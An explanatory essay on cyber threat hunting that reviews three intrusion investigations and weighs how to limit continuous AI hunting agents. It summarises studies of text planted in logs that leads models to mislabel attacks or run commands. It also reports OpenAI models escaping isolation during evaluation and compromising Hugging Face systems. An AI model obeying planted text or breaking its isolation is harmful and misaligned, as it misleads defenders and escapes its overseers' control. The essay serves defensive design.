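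The utility had been installing sensors from the security company Dragos since August, but the company's monitoring service was not yet fully connected. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that Dragos sped up the installation after the intrusion came to light, and investigators used the sensors to work out what had happened. The utility had chosen the monitoring system beforehand, but the faster installation and the search were improvised. It had some of the equipment it needed for months, but nobody there knew there was an intruder to look for until the FBI called.

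The persistent work may have happened elsewhere. *'Volt Typhoon' China-Backed APT Infiltrates US Critical Infrastructure Orgs* relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency found the first signs of the group in telecommunications networks in Guam. An intelligence agency can follow a group for years across many victims and watch the attackers' own servers. That is a form of open-ended pursuit, but it happens outside the network being defended, and a small utility could not do it with any hunting software.

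### The State Department's mailbox rule

In 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and private-sector experts.

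The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They could use it to forge tokens, which a mail service accepts as proof that somebody has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw meant it also gave access to the mailboxes of governments and companies.

On 15 June 2023, the State Department's SOC noticed unusual access to the department's mail system. The next day, one of the department's own detection rules, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The search began with these alerts, so it was not a pure hunt. CISA's threat hunters were already at the department on a routine visit, but the department's analysts found the intruder, and the hunters then switched to incident response. The rule was more effective than the hunters here, but one case can't show that this is generally true.

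Most of what made the discovery possible was in place beforehand. The department paid for a premium log of access to each mailbox, which few if any of the other victims had. Its analysts had drawn on three years' experience of odd mailbox activity to list the applications that normally opened mailboxes and write rules to flag any others. The intruder's access didn't fit this description of normal behaviour, so the analysts could detect it without having anticipated a stolen Microsoft key.

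CISA later imitated the theft and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided creating those log entries. Even a very skilled attacker using this method of reading email could not have evaded a query for them. The other victims mainly lacked the records. The Cyber Safety Review Board adds that few organisations examined this log in detail, and that small ones would struggle to do so.

The analysts also had to use judgement. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and called Microsoft the same day. They worked out what the intruder was after by noticing that the mailboxes belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. The government then used a legal order to obtain a copy of a server the intruder had rented.

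Other improvised steps failed. Microsoft first assumed that the intruder had stolen passwords or infected a device. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, but this did not help. Ten days after the State Department's call, Microsoft discovered that the tokens were forged.

Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had got the key, ranging from theft by an insider to a quantum computer that could break encryption. It assigned each hypothesis to a team, which had to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen again, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Bounded tools would need a similar division of labour, with people inventing hypotheses and separate teams testing them.

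Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had publicly named a file saved during a system crash as the most probable source, but it had no logs or other evidence that the key had ever been in such a file. The right explanation may not have been among the 46 hypotheses, or the records that would have confirmed it may never have existed. A single persistent investigator could have come up with another hypothesis but could not have recovered missing logs.

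Storm-0558 adapted when Microsoft blocked the stolen key. It tried to make new tokens, failed, and almost immediately turned to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain access. But phishing is one of the oldest attack techniques and is already on defenders' lists of known techniques.

The failed attempts helped Microsoft as well. By then, its own systems had stopped signing anything with the old key, so every use of the key was malicious. Finding the intruder's activity had first taken ten days of changing theories, but now it took only a simple search with almost no false matches. The case also gives some support to the pyramid's argument about making attackers' work harder. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of the group's servers had forced the group to use cruder ones for this operation, and that these were easier to identify.

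### From a second phone to SolarWinds

In late November 2020, staff at FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when popular new phones come out, and the company's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, called it a "severity-zero alert" in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. When asked, the employee said he had not registered a new phone.

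This search also began with an alert, which made it an incident response, but it was still the most open-ended of the three investigations. Mandia (2021) told the US Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that more than 100 employees worked on it almost around the clock for weeks. After exhausting nearly every lead on how the intruders had first got in, they traced the intrusion to a server running SolarWinds software. They decompiled the whole product into code that specialists could read and found malicious code in its official updates. On 12 December they told SolarWinds that its product had been compromised, and the next day they published ways to detect the code.

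FireEye had prepared the phone alert, the software that collected evidence, and a catalogue of traces from thousands of investigations over 17 years. The catalogue helped its investigators recognise the work of a foreign intelligence service. It also shows that memory can be kept in a record that outlasts any one case, though FireEye had experienced people to interpret it.

The investigators improvised when they took apart a supplier's software. A manager who set the scope in November would hardly have included that step, and a tool restricted to FireEye's logs could have stopped before answering the question. The investigators got further because they could keep widening the search. They didn't need an open-ended goal to do so, because they were trying to answer a definite question and could have asked permission each time they widened the search. Once somebody had named the SolarWinds product,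 examining it was a limited but very difficult task.

Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports that the intruders spent several months in the network and might be active for three hours one day and then absent for a week. A short hunt that looked only for live activity could easily have taken place while they were absent. Mandia says they used a combination of techniques that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before. Even so, they registered a phone, an ordinary action that an existing alert covered.

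### What the three cases can and cannot settle

| Case | Trigger | Fixed beforehand | Improvised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon at Littleton | A call from the FBI | The monitoring system, only partly in place | Faster installation and a search for what the intruders had done |
| State Department email | Alerts from the department's own rules | The premium log, the list of usual applications and the rules | Work on the intruder's rented server, and 46 hypotheses about the key |
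| FireEye | An alert about a second phone | The alert, tools for collecting evidence and the catalogue of past cases | Taking apart the SolarWinds software |

Each of these searches started from a lead, so they are better evidence about following a lead than about finding one. They are also famous partly because the investigators succeeded. The table could not include an intruder who set off no alert and came to no agency's attention, yet persistent hunting would matter most against that kind of intruder.

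The cases suggest that not every network needs its own open-ended investigation. FireEye took weeks to find the SolarWinds code, but other defenders could search for it immediately with the published detections. After the State Department's discovery, CISA told federal agencies which mailbox records to check. A new method may need a long, inventive investigation at one victim and much simpler searches at the rest. One victim still has to do that long investigation, and the work starts again when the intruders change their methods.

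The first victim's investigation is the hardest part to hand over to bounded tools. FireEye's investigation changed direction several times and ended outside the company's own logs. A series of short AI hunts might have followed the same route, with people approving each extension, but it would have needed a coordinator able to suspect a product that everyone trusted. A continuous agent would have needed the same ability, which it would not have gained by running longer.

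Persistent pursuit also achieves little without a first clue. The SolarWinds attack led to breaches at dozens of organisations, and Mandia testified that these victims did not know they had been breached until the police or a business partner told them.

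## If an AI agent hunts continuously, what can still be limited?

An AI agent could look for that first clue continuously. Jack Naglieri, chief executive of the security company Panther, proposes this "continuous agent hunting" in a 2026 column for SC Media. He says most organisations run formal hunts a few times a year at most, because hunting takes their most senior analysts away from other work. An agent would scan telemetry, form hypotheses, test them and report its findings without anyone having to start each hunt.

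### What a hunting scope fixes

People would guide the agent with a structured instruction called a "hunting scope". It describes the attackers to worry about (the threat model) and gives criteria for telling risky activity from routine. It also lists steps for enrichment, which means looking up further facts about an event, such as who owns an account.

Naglieri's example covers the system that controls what each person may do in a company's cloud services. The scope describes which permission changes are normal and which deserve a closer look, but not a particular attack. The agent might then connect three things that no single detection rule would have linked: a role that somebody changed by hand, a warning from a review of access rights, and a new policy that trusts an outside account.

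Google Cloud's *Threat Hunt agent overview* describes a more limited product. A person starts each hunt and picks its subject, such as an attacker group or an ATT&CK technique. Naglieri's agent would start its own hunts and choose its own hypotheses, but its scope would still set the subject, and its owner could limit much else.

| Property | In Naglieri's proposal | What the owner could still fix |
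|---|---|---|
| Goal | The scope sets the subject, and the agent chooses hypotheses | Which kinds of hypothesis need a person's approval |
| Steps | The scope lists enrichment steps, and the agent chooses the rest | A few searches that every inquiry must include |
| Access | A store of security data, enrichment sources and threat intelligence | Sensitive records only on request |
| Budget and end | The agent keeps running | A query limit for each inquiry and an expiry date for the scope |
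| Memory | The agent improves as it watches routine activity | Notes that people can read and correct |
| Action | Findings join the alert queue | No permission to change anything |

Naglieri gives no test results, and his company sells security software. The agent in his column reports to analysts, so his argument for letting agents investigate freely doesn't extend to letting them act freely.

### One suspicious account, three designs

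Suppose the invented firm's backup account logs in at three in the morning from a computer it has never used and copies the salary files. An administrator had moved the backup software to a new server the previous afternoon and forgotten to record the change. The agent wrongly concludes that someone has stolen the account's password.

If the agent can only read and report, an analyst who receives a mistaken finding looks into it, phones the administrator and closes the case. The mistake wastes about an hour, or more if the analyst believes the report and disables the account. Dropzone sells its agents with this limit. Brett Candon, a vice-president at the company, says in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that they work in a "read-only, investigate-only mode".

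An agent that may request more data could ask for the administrator's email. Requiring a manager's approval is a safeguard only if the manager sometimes refuses. If the manager agrees, the agent may find a message about the new server and drop its suspicion, but it will have read the administrator's private mail because of a mistake, and may have copied parts of it into its notes.

An agent that is allowed to disable accounts locks this one immediately, and 19 servers go without backups until somebody notices. If a disk fails that night, the firm loses a day's work.

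The agent can also make the opposite mistake and judge a thief's use of the account harmless. In that case, an agent that can disable accounts leaves this one alone, just as a read-only agent does, and neither alerts the analysts. More data might correct the mistake if the agent is unsure enough to ask for it. The power to act therefore makes false accusations more harmful but doesn't help with intruders the agent has failed to recognise.

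An owner can also restrict an agent to a short list of actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose language model chooses among six kinds of action, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user. The model supplies the target, and ordinary software checks the target's format and writes the command.

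In a test with 54 simulated alerts from three kinds of attack, the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six correctly blocked the address behind a password-guessing attack. One was meant to stop a program but had the wrong target, written in a format that the checking software rejects. The other four were for the third attack, which used a stolen account. The model proposed blocking the attacker's address each time and never proposed disabling the user.

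Koutidis and colleagues count this as successful containment because the model stayed within the permitted actions. But a thief with a working password can connect from another address. A format check would probably also accept the wrong employee's name, since it is a valid name. People had to approve every action in the test, so none of the 41 took effect.

### An agent that can read nearly everything

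A hunter needs broad access because nobody knows in advance which records will matter. Koutidis and colleagues point out that logs routinely contain passwords, internal addresses and personal data. An agent with read-only permissions could find an administrator's password in a log and use it if it can reach a login page. The firm therefore has to block the agent's network connections as well as withhold permissions.

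*Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (Darktrace, 2026) reports that 61% of respondents to the security company's survey named data exposure as a top risk of AI agents. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 78% of the 600 chief information security officers surveyed by another company, Trellix, included AI agents and machine accounts in their definition of insider risk.

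Restrictions can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A firm can limit the data an agent could misuse by using software to remove passwords from records before the agent sees them, and by granting temporary access to the records each inquiry needs. For example, the hunt for the DNS thief could have started with only DNS look-up records and added the finance department's logon records once one machine stood out.

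### Text that the intruder wrote

Logs store the names and requests that intruders send, so intruders write some of what a hunter reads. A language model that finds an instruction in a log may follow it, whereas a person will probably treat it as evidence of an attack.

Text planted in logs can mislead even a read-only assistant. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted such text in simulated logs and asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to analyse them. Without defences, the most effective text led the model to label 68% of malicious records harmless. The model did worse on summaries, up to 96% of which accepted the planted claim, left out the attack or played it down. Some kinds of planted text had almost no effect. Across all kinds and tasks, the average success rate of the planted text fell from about 27% without defences to 12% with the strongest one.

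*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models tools for running commands, and the test software intercepted the commands. When the models' job included fixing problems, the share of trials in which they tried to run the exact planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to report problems and not fix anything cut the rate to almost zero for most of them, but Llama still followed the planted text in 30% of trials. An instruction is therefore a weaker limit than withholding permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tried some other dangerous command in 19% of the trials in which it could make repairs, so resisting the planted command did not make it safe.

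As Shah notes, an agent with read-only tools cannot change a system, whatever it reads in the logs. But Pandey and Bhujang's results show that it can still give a false all-clear, which is a serious failure in a hunt because the intruder stays in the network.

Running an agent on a schedule doesn't protect it from misleading text. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. Text tailored to each service misled the agents in about 90% of 180 trials, whereas standard planted instructions never worked. The results were similar when the agents ran on a schedule without waiting for an alert, as a continuous hunter would. GPT-4.1, the newer of the two models tested, was somewhat harder to fool than GPT-4o.

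Pasquini and colleagues blocked these attacks by cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it, without making the agents worse at their work. Their method relies on text from outsiders mattering little when diagnosing a fault. In hunting, such text often matters a great deal, as with the DNS thief, where the long, strange look-ups were the evidence. A filter could give the agent the length and number of the look-ups and hide their wording. This would be harder with a suspicious command, because the hunter has to know what the command does.

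### A goal that is never finished

Even a small error rate produces many errors when an agent never stops. Suppose it examines 40 accounts a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. It would then make 146 false accusations a year, and if it is allowed to disable accounts, it would lock out nearly three innocent people a week.

If the agent only reports, analysts have to check its findings. In a survey of 250 professionals sponsored by the security company Prophet Security, respondents put the average investigation at about 75 minutes (IT-Online, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, 2026). At that rate, checking the false accusations would take 183 hours a year. Respondents also said they leave an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, so some of the agent's findings might go unchecked too.

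The firm needs limits on the agent's total activity, such as ten reports a day and one disabled account, because an agent with only a query limit for each inquiry can always open another inquiry. The system built by Koutidis and colleagues limits the number of actions in each round and sets a waiting period before the same rule can trigger action against the same target again. A monthly expiry date on the hunting scope would also force somebody to decide whether the agent should continue, as long as no other program renews the scope automatically.

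### Findings that no alert supports

In Naglieri's proposal, the queue holds both alerts from detection rules and the agent's findings. An analyst can check an alert by comparing the record with the rule. The agent's most valuable findings match no rule, so the analyst may have little except the agent's explanation to judge them by.

That explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026) reports that several SANS instructors warn about analysts who accept confident, well-formatted answers without the skill to question them. A respondent to another survey, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow."

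The firm can require the agent to attach the exact records and queries behind each finding. A separate program can rerun the queries, and the analyst can read the records before the agent's explanation. Like HunterAgent's checker, these checks confirm that the events happened but not that an intruder caused them.

The agent's dismissals need checking too, because nobody is likely to report the mistake when it overlooks an intruder. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. An analyst could review 20 randomly chosen dismissals a week, and a red team could plant attacks to check whether the agent notices them.

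### Memory outside the agent

Naglieri expects agents to get better at recognising anomalies the longer they watch a network. This requires some memory of past activity, but that memory can be stored outside the agent.

Sydney Marrone, who helped write the PEAK framework and leads threat hunting at the security company Nebulock, keeps hunt records in ordinary text files. Nebulock's *The Agentic Threat Hunting Framework* describes her approach, in which every hunt leaves a four-part record.

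- Learn: the background to the hunt. *A report describes malware that steals documents from Apple computers.*
- Observe: the hypothesis, with a description of normal and suspicious behaviour. *The malware would use Apple's scripting language to copy browser data into a temporary folder.*
- Check: the queries the hunter ran. *One lists every script that copied such files.*
- Keep: the results and what to do next. *One executive's computer matched.*

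Marrone describes five levels of use, from 0 to 4. At level 0, teams work by hand and their notes are scattered. At level 1, they write the structured records, and at level 2, an AI assistant can search them. At level 3, the assistant runs queries and updates the records. At level 4, several agents share the files, watch for new threats, and draft and run hunts, while people approve and refine the work. According to the software's PyPI download page, *Agentic Threat Hunting Framework*, teams can combine the framework with PEAK, TaHiTI or their own method.

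With such files, the agent could start every inquiry afresh and still learn from earlier ones. After the false alarm about the backup account, the file would record that the software had moved to a new server and that the administrator had confirmed it. People could correct or delete the entry, and the firm could replace the AI model and keep the files.

The files can also preserve mistakes and hostile text. If an intruder's words end up in a summary, every later run may read them. A person should therefore approve each entry the agent proposes, and each entry should include its source and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, an entry that marks a backup account as harmless could still shield an intruder who steals its password a year later.

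There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The summary of a talk by Marrone in SANS Institute's *SEC536* claims gains in speed and consistency, and mentions places where AI did not help. An independent test could run the same agent on the same hunts with and without the files, and put false entries in some of the files.

### How much autonomy security leaders grant

Strike48, a company that sells AI agents for security work, surveyed 534 security and IT leaders for a report on the second half of 2026. Agents could act with high or full autonomy in 30% of teams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. Another 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them first.

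The leaders' conditions for trusting an agent resemble the limits above. The most common was proven accuracy in their own environment (57%), followed by a full record of every action (53%). Leaders also wanted limits enforced by technical controls rather than by instructions alone (46%) and a reliable way to undo actions (40%).

Strike48 had asked 100 leaders similar questions in May. In its *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), 84% agreed that agents should handle basic analyst work, but only 22% were ready to fully automate even the simplest tasks. The share using agents rose from 36% in May to 74% in the later survey, though some of that increase may come from surveying different people.

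Other surveys produced quite different results. *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that only 25% of organisations told Flashpoint, another security company, that their threat intelligence teams use agents in production. In Dropzone's own survey, 23% wanted AI to investigate from start to finish by itself, and 22% wanted it to do so with human approval. All these sponsors sell security products and asked about security work in general, so the answers are a poor guide to how much freedom leaders would give a hunting agent.

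Tim Leehealey, a co-founder of Strike48, says the teams that achieve autonomy "break the work into narrow jobs" with fixed steps. If he is right, bounded tasks may persuade people to let an agent act unsupervised. But he is describing alert triage, where the alert provides a starting point that a hunter lacks.

### What the limits cost

The main drawback of limiting what an agent can do is delay. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that waiting leaves alerts uninvestigated while attackers speed up. It recommends that teams start with human approval and let AI act within set boundaries once it has a good record. Its main example is a customer of the security company Exaforce that cut its average investigation time by 95%. This example supports letting AI investigate, which a read-only agent can also do.

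Trellix's respondents said they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. A read-only agent could speed up detection, and one with permission to act could also speed up the response.

Even an agent with permission to act would not stop the fastest criminals from passing their access to a second gang, which took a median of 22 seconds in Mandiant's 2025 cases. The system built by Koutidis and colleagues needed 19 to 58 seconds just to propose an action, and its safety checks raised the median time for each call to the language model from 0.3 to 14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine. An automatic response could still limit the damage, because the second gang needs time to steal or encrypt anything.

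Whether an agent should act without waiting depends on how sure it is and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the account is stolen, C the cost of disabling it wrongly, and L the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is stolen. If the person would decide correctly, the agent should act alone only when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that wrongly disabling the backup account costs $2,000. If a gang is about to encrypt the servers and waiting an hour would cost $10,000, the agent should act once p, the probability that the account is compromised, exceeds 17%. If a spy is slowly copying files and waiting an hour would cost $100, p has to exceed 95%. Findings from a hunt are rarely that certain, because most odd activity turns out to be harmless.

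Hunting is most useful against intruders who stay for weeks or months, so waiting an hour usually does little harm. A firm can therefore keep its hunting agent read-only and let a separate response tool suspend accounts when it detects signs of imminent damage, such as mass encryption. If each suspension ends after 30 minutes unless a person extends it, a mistake might cost $100 instead of $2,000. In the case of the patient spy, the confidence needed to justify a suspension would then fall from 95% to 50%.

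Intruders could also exploit automatic suspension. An intruder who learns what triggers it could make the incident responders' accounts look stolen, locking the responders out during an attack. The firm could exempt those accounts, but then only a person could stop an intruder who had stolen one.
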